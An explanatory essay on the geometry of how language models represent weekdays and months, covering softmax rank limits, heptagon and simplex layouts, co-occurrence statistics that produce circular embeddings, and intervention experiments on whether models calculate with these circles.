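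The constancy premise can reasonably be read to mean that the odds between two days don't depend on other concepts such as language, so "Tuesday" minus "Monday" matches the German "Dienstag" minus "Montag". But Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues also assumes that the log-odds are the same in every context that leaves the concept open. For the days, this would make all six difference vectors multiples of one vector after projection, because vectors that have a constant dot product with every hidden state can differ only by a factor. The seven days would then lie on a line, but only because the theorem leaves out the contexts in which the odds between days change, and the number of dimensions the days need depends on those contexts.

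The layouts below are hypothetical, with numbers calculated from the softmax formula rather than measured in a model. They cover only the odds among the seven days and assume that other coordinates raise the logits of all seven above those of the rest of the vocabulary.

### Seven days on a line

If each day has a single number, from −3 for Monday to 3 for Sunday, and the hidden state is a single number t, then without biases a day's score is its number times t. Sunday scores highest when t is positive, Monday scores highest when t is negative, and all seven days tie when t is zero, so no value of t makes any other day the most probable. Thursday, at 0, never gets a probability above 1/7, however clearly the text points to it. Spacing the numbers differently doesn't help, because multiplying them by a nonzero t either keeps their order or reverses it.

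*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) calls a token unargmaxable if no hidden state makes it the most probable one. Without biases, a token is unargmaxable if its unembedding lies inside the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them. If the unembeddings all lie on a line, the hull is a segment, so only the tokens at its two ends can be the most probable.

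Adding a bias to each day's score lets every day win with only one coordinate, t. Suppose the days are numbered from k = 1 for Monday to k = 7 for Sunday, and day k has the score 2kt − k², where −k² is the bias. This score equals t² − (t − k)². The t² is the same for every day and cancels in the softmax, so the day whose number is closest to t wins. For example, Tuesday wins when t is between 1.5 and 2.5, and Thursday wins when it is between 3.5 and 4.5.

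A single direction is not enough for every mixture. Someone who writes a diary entry around midnight on Sunday might date it Sunday or Monday, and a good model would split its prediction between the two. Here, Sunday and Monday tie only at t = 4, where both score 7. Thursday scores 16 there, so it is about 8,100 times as probable as either. The two most probable days always have consecutive numbers, so Sunday and Monday are never the top two.

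Choosing other numbers and biases can't fix this for the whole week. Each day's score is a linear function of t. If each of the seven days has the highest score for some value of t, the top-scoring day changes exactly six times as t increases. The week has seven pairs of neighbouring days, so at least one pair can't tie for the highest score.

Biases also limit confidence. At t = 4, Thursday scores only 1 more than Wednesday and Friday, so its probability is 56%, and raising t shifts the prediction towards Friday instead of making Thursday more likely. Steeper biases would allow higher confidence. Grivas and colleagues show more generally that, with biases, the region of hidden states in which a token has the highest score can be bounded, so a network might never produce a hidden state inside it.

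A bias is equivalent to an extra coordinate of the hidden state that always equals 1. Day k then has the unembedding (2k, −k²), and the hidden state is (t, 1). The seven unembeddings lie on a parabola in a plane, but the hidden state can move only along a line. If the second coordinate can vary too, the hidden state (−4, −1) gives day k the score k² − 8k. This score is −7 for Sunday and Monday and lower for every other day, so these two days can now tie for the highest score.

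### A heptagon in the plane

The circle of weekdays uses the same two coordinates more symmetrically. Let the unembeddings be the corners of a regular heptagon of radius 1, with day k at angle θk, and let the hidden state have length κ and angle θ. The score of day k is then κcos(θ − θk). Each day has the highest score when θ is in its own sector, and neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, tie for the highest score on the border between their sectors.

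Monday and Thursday can't tie for the highest score. Their scores are equal in only two directions. One points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, which both score higher, and the other points at Saturday, which also scores higher. But it is easy to write a text where Monday and Thursday should tie for the top, such as "The bins are emptied on Mondays and Thursdays. The next collection is on". If both days are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest cross-entropy possible with the heptagon gives Monday and Thursday 15% each, and Tuesday and Wednesday 20% each.

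The heptagon has this limitation because some of its sides and diagonals are parallel. The vector from Monday to Thursday is parallel to the vector from Tuesday to Wednesday and 2.25 times as long. By the log-odds identity, the log-odds of Thursday over Monday are 2.25 times those of Wednesday over Tuesday in every context.

The heptagon also needs a longer hidden state to make a confident prediction. When the hidden state points in Monday's direction, Monday's score exceeds its neighbours' by 0.377κ. Odds of 100 to 1 over a neighbour require a difference of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, so the length κ has to be about 12.2. With one-hot unembeddings, a length of 4.6 is enough. This comparison slightly favours the one-hot code, because at 100 to 1 Monday gets 98% in the heptagon and only 94% in the one-hot code, where six competitors instead of two have a hundredth of its probability.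 However, the one-hot code needs a length of only 5.7 to reach 98%. Length is limited because the final normalisation roughly fixes the total length of the hidden state, which also has to carry everything else that affects the next token. Training could lengthen the unembeddings instead.

Grivas and colleagues measure such limits by counting the orders in which a softmax can rank tokens by probability. Four tokens have 24 possible rankings, but only 12 can occur with two coordinates and no biases. Likewise, seven tokens in a plane can produce at most 42 of their 5,040 rankings. If the tokens sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, only 14 can occur, because many of the lines joining corners are parallel, which makes several pairs of tokens switch places at once. All rankings become possible when the number of coordinates is one less than the number of tokens, so the seven days need six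 coordinates.

### Adding a second harmonic

The two coordinates of the heptagon form a Fourier feature, a pair that holds the cosine and sine of a quantity for a given period, here seven days. Adding a second pair with half the period gives day k the unembedding (cos θk, sin θk, cos 2θk, sin 2θk). With these four coordinates, any two days can tie for the highest logit.

To see why, take two days at the angles α and β, and give day k the score

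−c(1 − cos(θk − α))(1 − cos(θk − β)),

where c is a positive number. Each bracket is zero for its own day and positive for every other day. The product is therefore zero for the two chosen days and positive for the other five, and the minus sign puts the chosen days on top. Multiplying out the brackets leaves a constant, which cancels in the softmax, and a weighted sum of the four coordinates. The weights are the hidden state.

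For Monday and Thursday with c = 10, the hidden state is roughly (1.0, 4.3, 4.5, −2.2). Monday and Thursday get about 49% each. Tuesday and Wednesday, which ranked above them with the heptagon, are now about 100 times less probable than either.

Without biases, two tokens can tie for the top if an edge of the convex hull joins their unembeddings. In a heptagon, edges join only neighbours, but the seven points in four dimensions form a cyclic polytope, in which an edge joins every pair of corners. Three dimensions would be too few, because a solid with seven corners has at most 15 edges and there are 21 pairs.

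Some mixtures of three days are still impossible. For a gym class on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, those three days would have to tie for the top, but in the cyclic polytope three days can do so only if at least two of them are neighbours. A third harmonic removes this restriction and raises the number of coordinates to six. The table omits the case where the hidden state is zero and, without biases, all seven days tie.

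| Layout | Coordinates | Days that can win | Pairs that can tie for the top (of 21) | Triples that can tie for the top (of 35) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line without biases | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Line with biases | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Heptagon | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Two harmonics | 4 | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Three harmonics | 6 | 7 | 21 | 35 |

The number of coordinates needed for the output therefore depends on which mixed predictions the data contain. If texts only left doubt between neighbouring days, two coordinates would be nearly enough. Texts about bin collections require more, and gym timetables more still. The exact probabilities matter as well as the ties. If each row of a table contains the six log-odds for one context, the table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is the smallest number of coordinates that can reproduce every prediction without bias terms.

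### Categorical concepts as simplices

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) also arrive at six dimensions, but from a different starting point, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They extend their earlier definition of a concept's direction to categorical concepts, which can have any number of values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish. Each value gets its own vector. Adding the vector to the hidden state must make the value more probable without changing the relative odds among the tokens that have the value, or among those that lack it. In the ideal case, all tokens with the value therefore have the same dot product with the vector, as "cat" and "dog" would with the vector for mammal.

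Their Theorem 8 concerns a concept with k mutually exclusive values. If some hidden state can make the model output each probability distribution over those values, the k vectors form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions. This is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. For the seven days, the simplex has seven corners and six dimensions. The condition can only cover distributions without zeros, because a softmax never outputs an exact zero.

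The heptagon fails this theorem's condition, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. For example, it can't split probability evenly between Monday and Thursday. It also lacks the vectors that Park and colleagues start from. A vector for Monday would have to make Monday more probable without changing the odds among the other six days, but any move towards Monday in the plane also makes Tuesday more probable relative to Thursday. If such vectors exist for all seven days, they are automatically independent and form a simplex. Most of the theorem's content is therefore in its assumption about which predictions the model can make. Whether weekdays satisfy that assumption depends on the data and the training.

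In a talk on the paper, Park and colleagues say the obstacle they had to overcome was that "a linear direction can only encode a binary concept". This is too strong if "encode" means only that each value can be the most probable, since the line with biases allows that. It is right under their own definition. Moving along the line from Monday to Sunday makes each day in between the most probable in turn, so the line can't contrast Monday with Sunday in isolation.

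They tested their account on the unembeddings of Gemma-2B, a Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They used 957 categories of at least 50 words each from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. A single weekday would probably not meet that minimum, because it has only a few spellings and abbreviations. In their plots, the words for mammals, birds and fish cluster near the corners of a triangle, and adding reptiles gives a tetrahedron.

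The shape alone is weak evidence, because almost any four points in a space with thousands of dimensions form a tetrahedron. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to the right angles that Park and colleagues found between a category and its subdivisions. Park and colleagues measured these angles after applying a whitening transformation, which rescales the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in every direction. According to the critique, this transformation makes almost all vectors nearly perpendicular to each other.

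Park replied with a control experiment in which the vectors for a category and its subcategories came from separately drawn samples of words. The right angles held for the real unembeddings but not for shuffled ones, which is a good defense of the right angles. On the simplex, Park replied that the contribution is defining vectors with a magnitude, and that the shapes follow naturally from this. That makes the simplex more a consequence of the definition than a discovery about Gemma.

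A simplex also doesn't have to be regular. Shrinking the second and third harmonics of the three-harmonic layout to a tenth of their size leaves the seven points spanning six dimensions, so the model can still produce every mixture. But 98% of the points' variance then lies in the plane of the first harmonic, so a plot of the two main directions would show a heptagon. To split its prediction between Monday and Thursday, the model would need a second-harmonic component in the hidden state ten times as long as before. A circle in a plot is therefore compatible with Theorem 8, because only the small remaining directions distinguish a flat heptagon from a flattened simplex.

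One could also try to keep the binary premise by describing each value with several yes-or-no attributes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) models a concept as a region where several attributes hold at once, each with its own direction and threshold. "Bird", for instance, could be the region for things that can fly, have feathers and lay eggs. Three attributes have eight combinations, which is enough to label seven days. But the log-odds argument also needs pairs of tokens that differ in one attribute and nothing else. It is hard to think of attributes that provide such pairs for days of the week. "Falls on the weekend" separates Saturday from Friday, but the two also differ in their place in the week.

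### Limits in trained models

A language model's hidden state has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so its softmax can't produce every distribution over the vocabulary. Grivas and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. For each token, they searched for a hidden state, with entries between −100 and 100, that gives it a higher score than every other token. They resolved most cases with a fast search and the rest with linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities.

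Grivas and colleagues found no unargmaxable tokens in the seven language models they checked, which included BERT and GPT-2. They did find some in 13 of 143 translation models. All 13 came from one family, with 512 dimensions and biases, and most of the affected tokens were single characters or rare fragments. Even with random weights, they expect no unargmaxable tokens in a vocabulary of 10,000 above about 30 dimensions.

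Common words such as "Thursday" are thus very unlikely to be unargmaxable. But the test checks only whether a single token can have the highest score, and even the line with biases passes it for all seven days. A stricter test would check whether a model can give Monday and Thursday equal top probability. The same linear programming could check this with a constraint that the two scores be equal, but Grivas and colleagues did not test pairs.

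Training may also produce more dimensions than the predictions require. A classifier whose training examples each have one correct label has no mixed predictions to learn, so a flat polygon would be enough. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier work that found the categories in such networks instead converge to the corners of a simplex at the final layer, and later work that extended this result to next-token prediction by treating each context as an example with a probability for every token. One possible reason, suggested by the weekday example, is that a one-hot code, whose points form a simplex, can separate the days using a hidden state with a much smaller norm than a heptagon needs.

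## How word statistics produce circles for weekdays and months

The log-odds identity applies to a model's last step, but the circles that Engels and colleagues found are in earlier layers. These circles may come from patterns in the training text, where January appears near February more often than near August. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that such patterns are enough to arrange the months in a circle, even in models far simpler than a transformer.

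### From word counts to vectors

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, the same in every sentence. Methods such as word2vec learn these vectors only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and let P(i, j) be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If words were scattered independently, P(i, j) would equal P(i)·P(j). Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from independence on a logarithmic scale:

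PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))].

Differences in PMI are closely related to log-odds. For a word i and two other words a and b,

PMI(i, a) − PMI(i, b) = log [P(a | i) / P(b | i)] − log [P(a) / P(b)],

where P(a | i) is the probability that a word near i is a. The right-hand side is the amount by which the presence of i shifts the log-odds of a over b. If the words have vectors w whose dot products equal the PMI, this shift is w(i)·(w(a) − w(b)). That is the softmax identity again, with the logarithm of each word's frequency as its bias, except that it concerns nearby words instead of the next one.

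Instead of PMI, Karkada and colleagues use a similar measure, the difference between P(i, j) and P(i)·P(j) divided by their average. For a pair that co-occurs twice as often as expected by chance, PMI is 0.69 and this measure is 0.67. The measure is easier to approximate because it always lies between −2 and 2, whereas PMI is minus infinity for a pair that never co-occurs.

Earlier work had shown that word2vec roughly factorises the matrix of these values, which has one row and one column per word. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. An embedding with d dimensions uses the d eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. A word's coordinate along each one is its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value. The shape the months form therefore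 depends on the leading eigenvectors.

### Why equal intervals produce waves

Karkada and colleagues assume that the rate at which two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and March therefore have the same relative rate as June and August. In the part of the co-occurrence matrix that covers the months, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, wrapping around at the end. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are cosine and sine waves around the cycle.

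To see why, take a wave that has the value cos θ at some month and advances by an angle φ per month. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each value with a weighted sum of all the values around the cycle. The two months that are d steps away have the same weight, and together they contribute a multiple of

cos(θ + dφ) + cos(θ − dφ) = 2·cos(dφ)·cos θ.

This is the original value times a factor that is the same for every month, so the wave is an eigenvector and the factor is its eigenvalue. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, and each such pair of waves places the months on a circle.

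For a small example, suppose the matrix for the seven days has the value 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for days two apart and 0.125 for days three apart. These numbers are invented. The wave that completes one cycle per week advances by 51.4° per day, so its eigenvalue is

1 + 2·(0.5·cos 51.4° + 0.25·cos 102.9° + 0.125·cos 154.3°) ≈ 1.29.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue of each wave in the pair | Pair's share of the variance |
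| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.29 | 60.6% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 22.7% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 16.7% |

A seventh eigenvector, with eigenvalue 2.75, has the same value for every day. Centring, which subtracts the days' average vector, removes it.

A plot of the two leading components shows a perfect heptagon with about 61% of the variance. The other 39% lies in four further dimensions, so the seven points span six dimensions and form a simplex. The simplex is distorted, because Monday and Thursday are 1.32 times as far apart as neighbouring days. This ratio would be 1 in a regular simplex and 2.25 in a flat heptagon, so by this measure the points are closer to a regular simplex than to the heptagon in the plot. This is another simplex that looks like a circle in a plot. If these vectors were unembeddings, they would allow ties between any of the days.

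The circle's share depends partly on the value for a day with itself. Raising that value from 1 to 2 adds 1 to every eigenvalue and lowers the circle's share to 45%, which is still the largest. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential fall-off with distance describes the months in Wikipedia well, except for the value for a month with itself. According to their formula, if the embedding keeps all the waves, an exponential fall-off puts at most about 63% of the months' variance in the circle, however slowly the values decline. The faster waves, or higher harmonics, make the circle ripple through other dimensions, and the strongest of them gives the months a saddle shape in three dimensions.

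### Months, dates and years in real models

Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on about 2.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They also collected hidden states from Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". In both, the months formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the predicted pattern. When they treated each of the 365 calendar dates as one word, the embeddings also followed the predicted waves. They did not test weekdays, so applying the theory to the week relies on analogy with the months.

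Karkada and colleagues applied the same idea to years, which don't wrap around. The waves therefore don't have to complete a whole number of cycles, and the years form an open, rippled curve. The curve had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that how often two years co-occur no longer depends only on the interval between them. The word "May" caused a similar problem for the months. Because it is also a verb, its vector fell off the circle, so they left it out when computing the plane for the word embeddings.

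The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves well but usually not their absolute sizes. One reason is that about half the eigenvalues of the full matrix are negative. The lengths of the vectors depend on the absolute values of the eigenvalues, which the fitted curve doesn't account for.

The ripples also appear in the circles that started this research. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took the weekday and month features that Engels and colleagues had extracted from Mistral 7B, scaled every vector to length 1 and plotted three components instead of two. The points rise and fall along the third component, which the original plots left out.

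Modell and colleagues explain the bends by the extra functions that the bends make linearly readable. They describe a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They prove that if the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby values falls smoothly with the squared distance between those values, lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve bends. For calendar dates in an OpenAI embedding model, lengths along the curve correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates.

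The two theories don't fit together exactly. With an exponential fall-off, the squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the interval, at least for short intervals. This makes the curve so jagged that its measured length grows without limit as the measuring steps get finer, so the smoothness condition fails. Keeping only the leading waves makes the curve smooth again, which may be why Modell and colleagues usually had to project onto a few components before the distances matched.

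Their results also show that equal intervals are only an approximation. In GPT-2 small, later years of the twentieth century were further apart than earlier ones. The fit became good (a correlation of 0.99) when they measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) found uneven spacing in months too, with June, July and August closer together than the winter months in a two-dimensional map of a model's hidden states. This kind of distortion preserves the order, but the eigenvectors are no longer exact waves.

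### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

If the circle came only from how often months appear near each other, deleting that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting all 144 month-by-month entries of the co-occurrence matrix to zero, as if months co-occurred exactly as often as chance. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but zeroing the entries is a cleaner intervention, because deleting sentences would also change how often "December" appears near "Christmas".

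With 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings still placed the months in the correct order around a circle, again excluding "May". The dot products between the months' vectors were also close to the co-occurrence values that the experiment had erased.

Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often in text about winter and "beach" in text about summer. Suppose the time of year t is a hidden variable behind all these words, and each word i has a season tᵢ in which it is most common:

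P(i | t) = P(i)·[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If the words are independent once the time of year is known, averaging over t makes the PMI of two words depend only on the gap between their seasons. The months then belong to a much larger circulant pattern. Its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the damage from changing 144 entries stays the same size. With enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors barely change. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the zeros, but one with 1,000 dimensions has to rely on the leading eigenvectors.

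In a smaller supporting test, Karkada and colleagues built a matrix from only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, with the entries for pairs of months still set to zero, and recovered the months' order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", they could no longer recover it. The error fell roughly with the square root of the number of seasonal words.

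Words such as "weekend" and "church" might provide similar support for weekdays, but it is still unknown whether English has enough words whose use follows a weekly cycle, and this experiment doesn't address that question.

### Directions from binary attributes

The same kind of matrix also produces single directions. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of binary attributes, such as whether it is royal and whether it is male or female. Each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently, so the ratio P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j)) is a product with one factor per attribute.

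Take royalty with strength r and gender with strength s, both between 0 and 1. In the symmetric case, two words that agree on an attribute get a factor of 1 plus its strength, and two words that disagree get 1 minus its strength. The three leading eigenvectors of the matrix of ratios give these vectors, up to a common scale:

| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | 1 | −√r | −√s |
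| woman | 1 | −√r | √s |
| king | 1 | √r | −√s |
| queen | 1 | √r | √s |

"King" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman", so the four words form a parallelogram and gender has a single direction. But the matrix of ratios has a fourth eigenvector, for the product of royalty and gender, with entries of √(rs) for "man" and "queen" and −√(rs) for "king" and "woman". Including this eigenvector breaks the parallelogram. Taking the logarithm of the ratios removes it by turning a product over attributes into a sum. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, analogies hold exactly for PMI whatever the strengths of the attributes. On a benchmark of 19,544 analogies, embeddings built from the logarithm of Wikipedia's co-occurrence ratios did better than embeddings built from the ratios.

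This resembles the constancy premise. Replacing "king" with "queen" changes the odds of a nearby word by the same factor as replacing "man" with "woman". That factor may depend on the nearby word's gender, but not on royalty. Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues requires the log-odds to be the same in every context that leaves gender open. Here, the log-odds can vary with gender, and the difference vectors are still parallel.

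As with the months, the structure survives when the most direct evidence is missing. When Korchinski and colleagues set the co-occurrences of analogy pairs such as "king" and "queen" to zero, accuracy on Wikipedia hardly dropped. In their artificial model, analogies also survived after they discarded 85% of the words and added noise.

An attribute can also have a third, neutral value, for words that express neither pole. The same direction still separates the two poles, and a weaker second direction separates neutral words from both. The three values form a flattened triangle, nearly a line with the neutral value in the middle. If all three were interchangeable, the triangle would be equilateral.

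### One matrix, different symmetries

A binary attribute is a cycle with two values. Its matrix has one number on the diagonal and another off it, so it is circulant, and its only non-constant wave, which alternates between +1 and −1, is a single direction. A cycle of seven has three pairs of non-constant waves, which is why a concept with more values can form a circle. If all seven values were equally related, the six eigenvalues for those waves would be equal and the points would form a regular simplex.

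Karkada and colleagues combine the two cases in a model where each word has a season and a list of binary attributes that act independently. The PMI is then the sum of a seasonal term, one term per attribute and a constant. Apart from the constant wave, each eigenvector belongs to either the season or a single attribute. The months' circle and the gender direction lie at right angles in the same embedding. Log-ratio statistics can therefore produce either circles or single directions, depending on the symmetry of the data. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this approach to hierarchical concepts.

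Du, He and Su (2026) prove a similar result for the softmax in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*. They treat the last hidden states and the unembeddings as freely adjustable vectors with a limited total squared length, and look for the vectors that minimise the cross-entropy. In one example, the text "A project starts on Monday and finishes on" continues with Tuesday in 50% of cases, Wednesday in 30% and Thursday in 20%, and the pattern shifts with the starting day. In every optimal solution, the dot products between the days' unembeddings form a circulant matrix. If all the values are instead interchangeable in the data, the unembeddings form a regular simplex.

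A regular simplex also has a circulant matrix, so a circulant matrix doesn't guarantee a flat circle. The solution's flatness depends on the limit on vector length. In Du and colleagues' formula, this limit caps the summed sizes of the waves that make up the scores, which favours using few waves. If the cap is tight enough, the best solution uses only the frequency at which the target probabilities vary most. In the project example, the targets' strength is 0.77 at one cycle per week, 0.33 at two and 0.36 at three, so a tight cap produces a flat heptagon. A looser cap allows more waves. Softmax training can therefore favour a circle at the output when the data are cyclic and long vectors are penalised.

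### Circles from compression and circles from a task

Cyclic data don't always produce a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. When each list was compressed to 1,000 numbers, the vectors for the months formed a circle that matched the months' correlations in the data.

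The circle helps because related words can share dimensions. The vector for "December" points partly towards "Christmas", so when both words are in a passage, each helps reconstruct the other. When all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. When the autoencoder had more dimensions, sharing was no longer necessary, and the months moved towards perpendicular directions. In a test on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations, the circle appeared only when the code had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each had its own direction.

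Word embeddings behave differently from autoencoders, which use the correlations only to save space. Word embeddings have to reproduce the correlations themselves, and extra dimensions only add the smaller waves. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, pushes autoencoders back towards shared dimensions. Prieto and colleagues suggest that this is one reason language models trained with weight decay show similar structure.

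A circle can also appear when the data have no cyclic correlations. Networks trained to add numbers on a cycle, as on a clock face, develop circles even though each pair of numbers appears only once in the data. Prieto and colleagues call these **value-coding** features because the network needs the values of the cosine and sine for its calculation, and plotting one against the other draws a circle. In their version of this task, accuracy was 94% when they kept only the cosine and sine coordinates and 3% when they removed them. They contrast these with **presence-coding** features, which detect whether something is there, such as the word "January". The arrangement of presence-coding features depends on correlations and limited space.

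A plot of months in a language model could show either kind, so it doesn't reveal whether the model calculates with the circle.

### From word vectors to deep layers

The theorems of Karkada and colleagues are about word embeddings, which have no layers. For Gemma, they only observe that the same shapes appear. The prompts end with the month's name, so some of the circle could come from that word's input vector, which the residual stream carries forward. The theorems don't show that later layers must preserve the circle.

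The theory gives each word one fixed vector, so it cannot describe how a model uses context to work out which meaning of a word is intended. Gemma did this with "May". When the prompt was the word alone, "May" lay off the circle of months in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded over successive layers.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied how the layers change this geometry. They measured the average attention from each word to every other word and used it to predict how the words' average hidden states move from layer to layer. The predictions were accurate for models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and more accurate than those made from co-occurrence. Average attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may be why theories based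 on word counts work as well as they do. Early in training, replacing attention with its average barely worsened the model's predictions. Later in training, it made them noticeably worse, because the model had begun to rely on the particular context.

Results on numbers are another reason for caution. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic patterns in the number vectors of transformers, other language models and even classical word embeddings. But a linear probe could cleanly read a number's remainder after division from only some of these systems. Whether it could depended on the combination of data, architecture and optimiser, and the periodic patterns persisted even when changes to the data made the probes worse. Word statistics can therefore explain why a periodic pattern is present without explaining whether a deep network turns it into something it can use.

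## Whether language models calculate with the weekday and month circles

Calendar arithmetic is a natural test of whether a language model uses its weekday and month circles, because adding three days to Friday means rotating Friday's point by three sevenths of a turn. Two groups of researchers altered models' hidden states while the models solved such problems. In 2024, one group found that the calculation uses the input day encoded on the circle. In 2026, the other found that a similar model adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum back into a day or month.

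### Moving the input day around its circle

Engels and colleagues gave models 49 prompts that ask which day comes one to seven days after a given day, and 144 that ask which month comes one to twelve months after a given month. They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right day or month higher than the others.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
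| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | near chance | near chance |

GPT-2 fails at arithmetic with days and months even though it has circles for both, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can do the arithmetic. Mistral and Llama failed at the same kind of sum when it was written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

Mistral's errors are mixed evidence about how it computes its answers. Of its 19 wrong months, 17 were exactly one month too early, which could come from a rotation that stops short or from an inexact sum. But it also failed all seven prompts about the day seven days later, where a full turn would return to the starting day. It output "Sunday" for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, which is hard to explain as a rotation.

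To test the circle directly, Engels and colleagues intervened on the hidden state at the token for the input day. They reduced the hidden states at one layer to their top five principal components, then fitted a circular probe, a linear map from those five numbers to the day's ideal position on a circle. In a prompt about Monday, for example, they could then insert the ideal point for Thursday and run the remaining layers. They replaced the rest of that hidden state with its average over all prompts, because it might also encode that the day was Monday.

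They measured how far the scores moved from the original answer towards the answer for the new day or month, over 294 such replacements for days and 1,584 for months. In early layers, the effect was almost as large as that of copying in the entire hidden state from a prompt about the new day, and sometimes larger than that of copying all five principal components. The results were clearest for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the input day to the last token, so changing it at its original position comes too late.

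This is good evidence that two coordinates are enough to represent the day, since the intervention removes all other information about it from the hidden state. It is weaker evidence about how the network then computes its answer, because a network that divided the plane into seven sectors and looked up an answer for each would respond to these replacements in the same way as one that rotated the point.

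A second experiment has the same ambiguity. At layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues inserted points at 21 distances from the centre and 100 angles, and recorded the top-scoring answer for each. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. Both a rotation and a lookup by sector would depend on the angle. (Whether points between two weekdays mean anything to the model is a separate question.)

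They also looked for the answer at the last token, where the main principal components showed no circle. So they used a regression to subtract everything that depended only on the input day or only on the number of days. At layer 25 of Mistral, the remainder formed a very clear circle of answers. The subtraction can't remove any part of such a circle, because for any fixed input day, the cosine and sine of the answer's angle average to zero over the seven possible numbers of days.

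Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that the model might compute the answer with trigonometry, as some small networks do, but they found no small set of neurons that did so.

### Small networks that rotate

The small networks learn only modular addition, in which the count returns to zero on reaching a fixed number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, and the network eventually solved nearly all the others.

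The network converts each number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. Its attention and feed-forward parts then combine the pairs for a and b using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc),

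which is highest when c is the correct sum. The right-hand side is a dot product between a vector for the sum and a vector for c. This is the heptagon layout for weekdays with 113 corners instead of seven, and it satisfies the log-odds identity without any single direction for the sum.

On a single circle of 113 points, the correct answer's two neighbours would score only 0.15% lower than it does. The network therefore uses five values of the frequency w. Each value arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order, so the wrong answers that score nearly as high differ from circle to circle, and only the correct answer scores highest on all five. Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, and performance improved slightly when they removed all the others.

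Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and showed that similar networks often learn a different one. Their opening example, 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), happens to be the sum behind "six months after August". In their alternative, the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the points for a and b. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

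so it lies on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum, at a distance that depends on the difference. If the two points are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and the sum is lost. Using several circles reduces the problem: one such network scored 33% with a single circle and 91% with three. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, while the Pizza algorithm needs only an operation like taking the absolute value, which ordinary neurons can easily do. So even in a network that uses its circles, finding the circle doesn't identify the algorithm.

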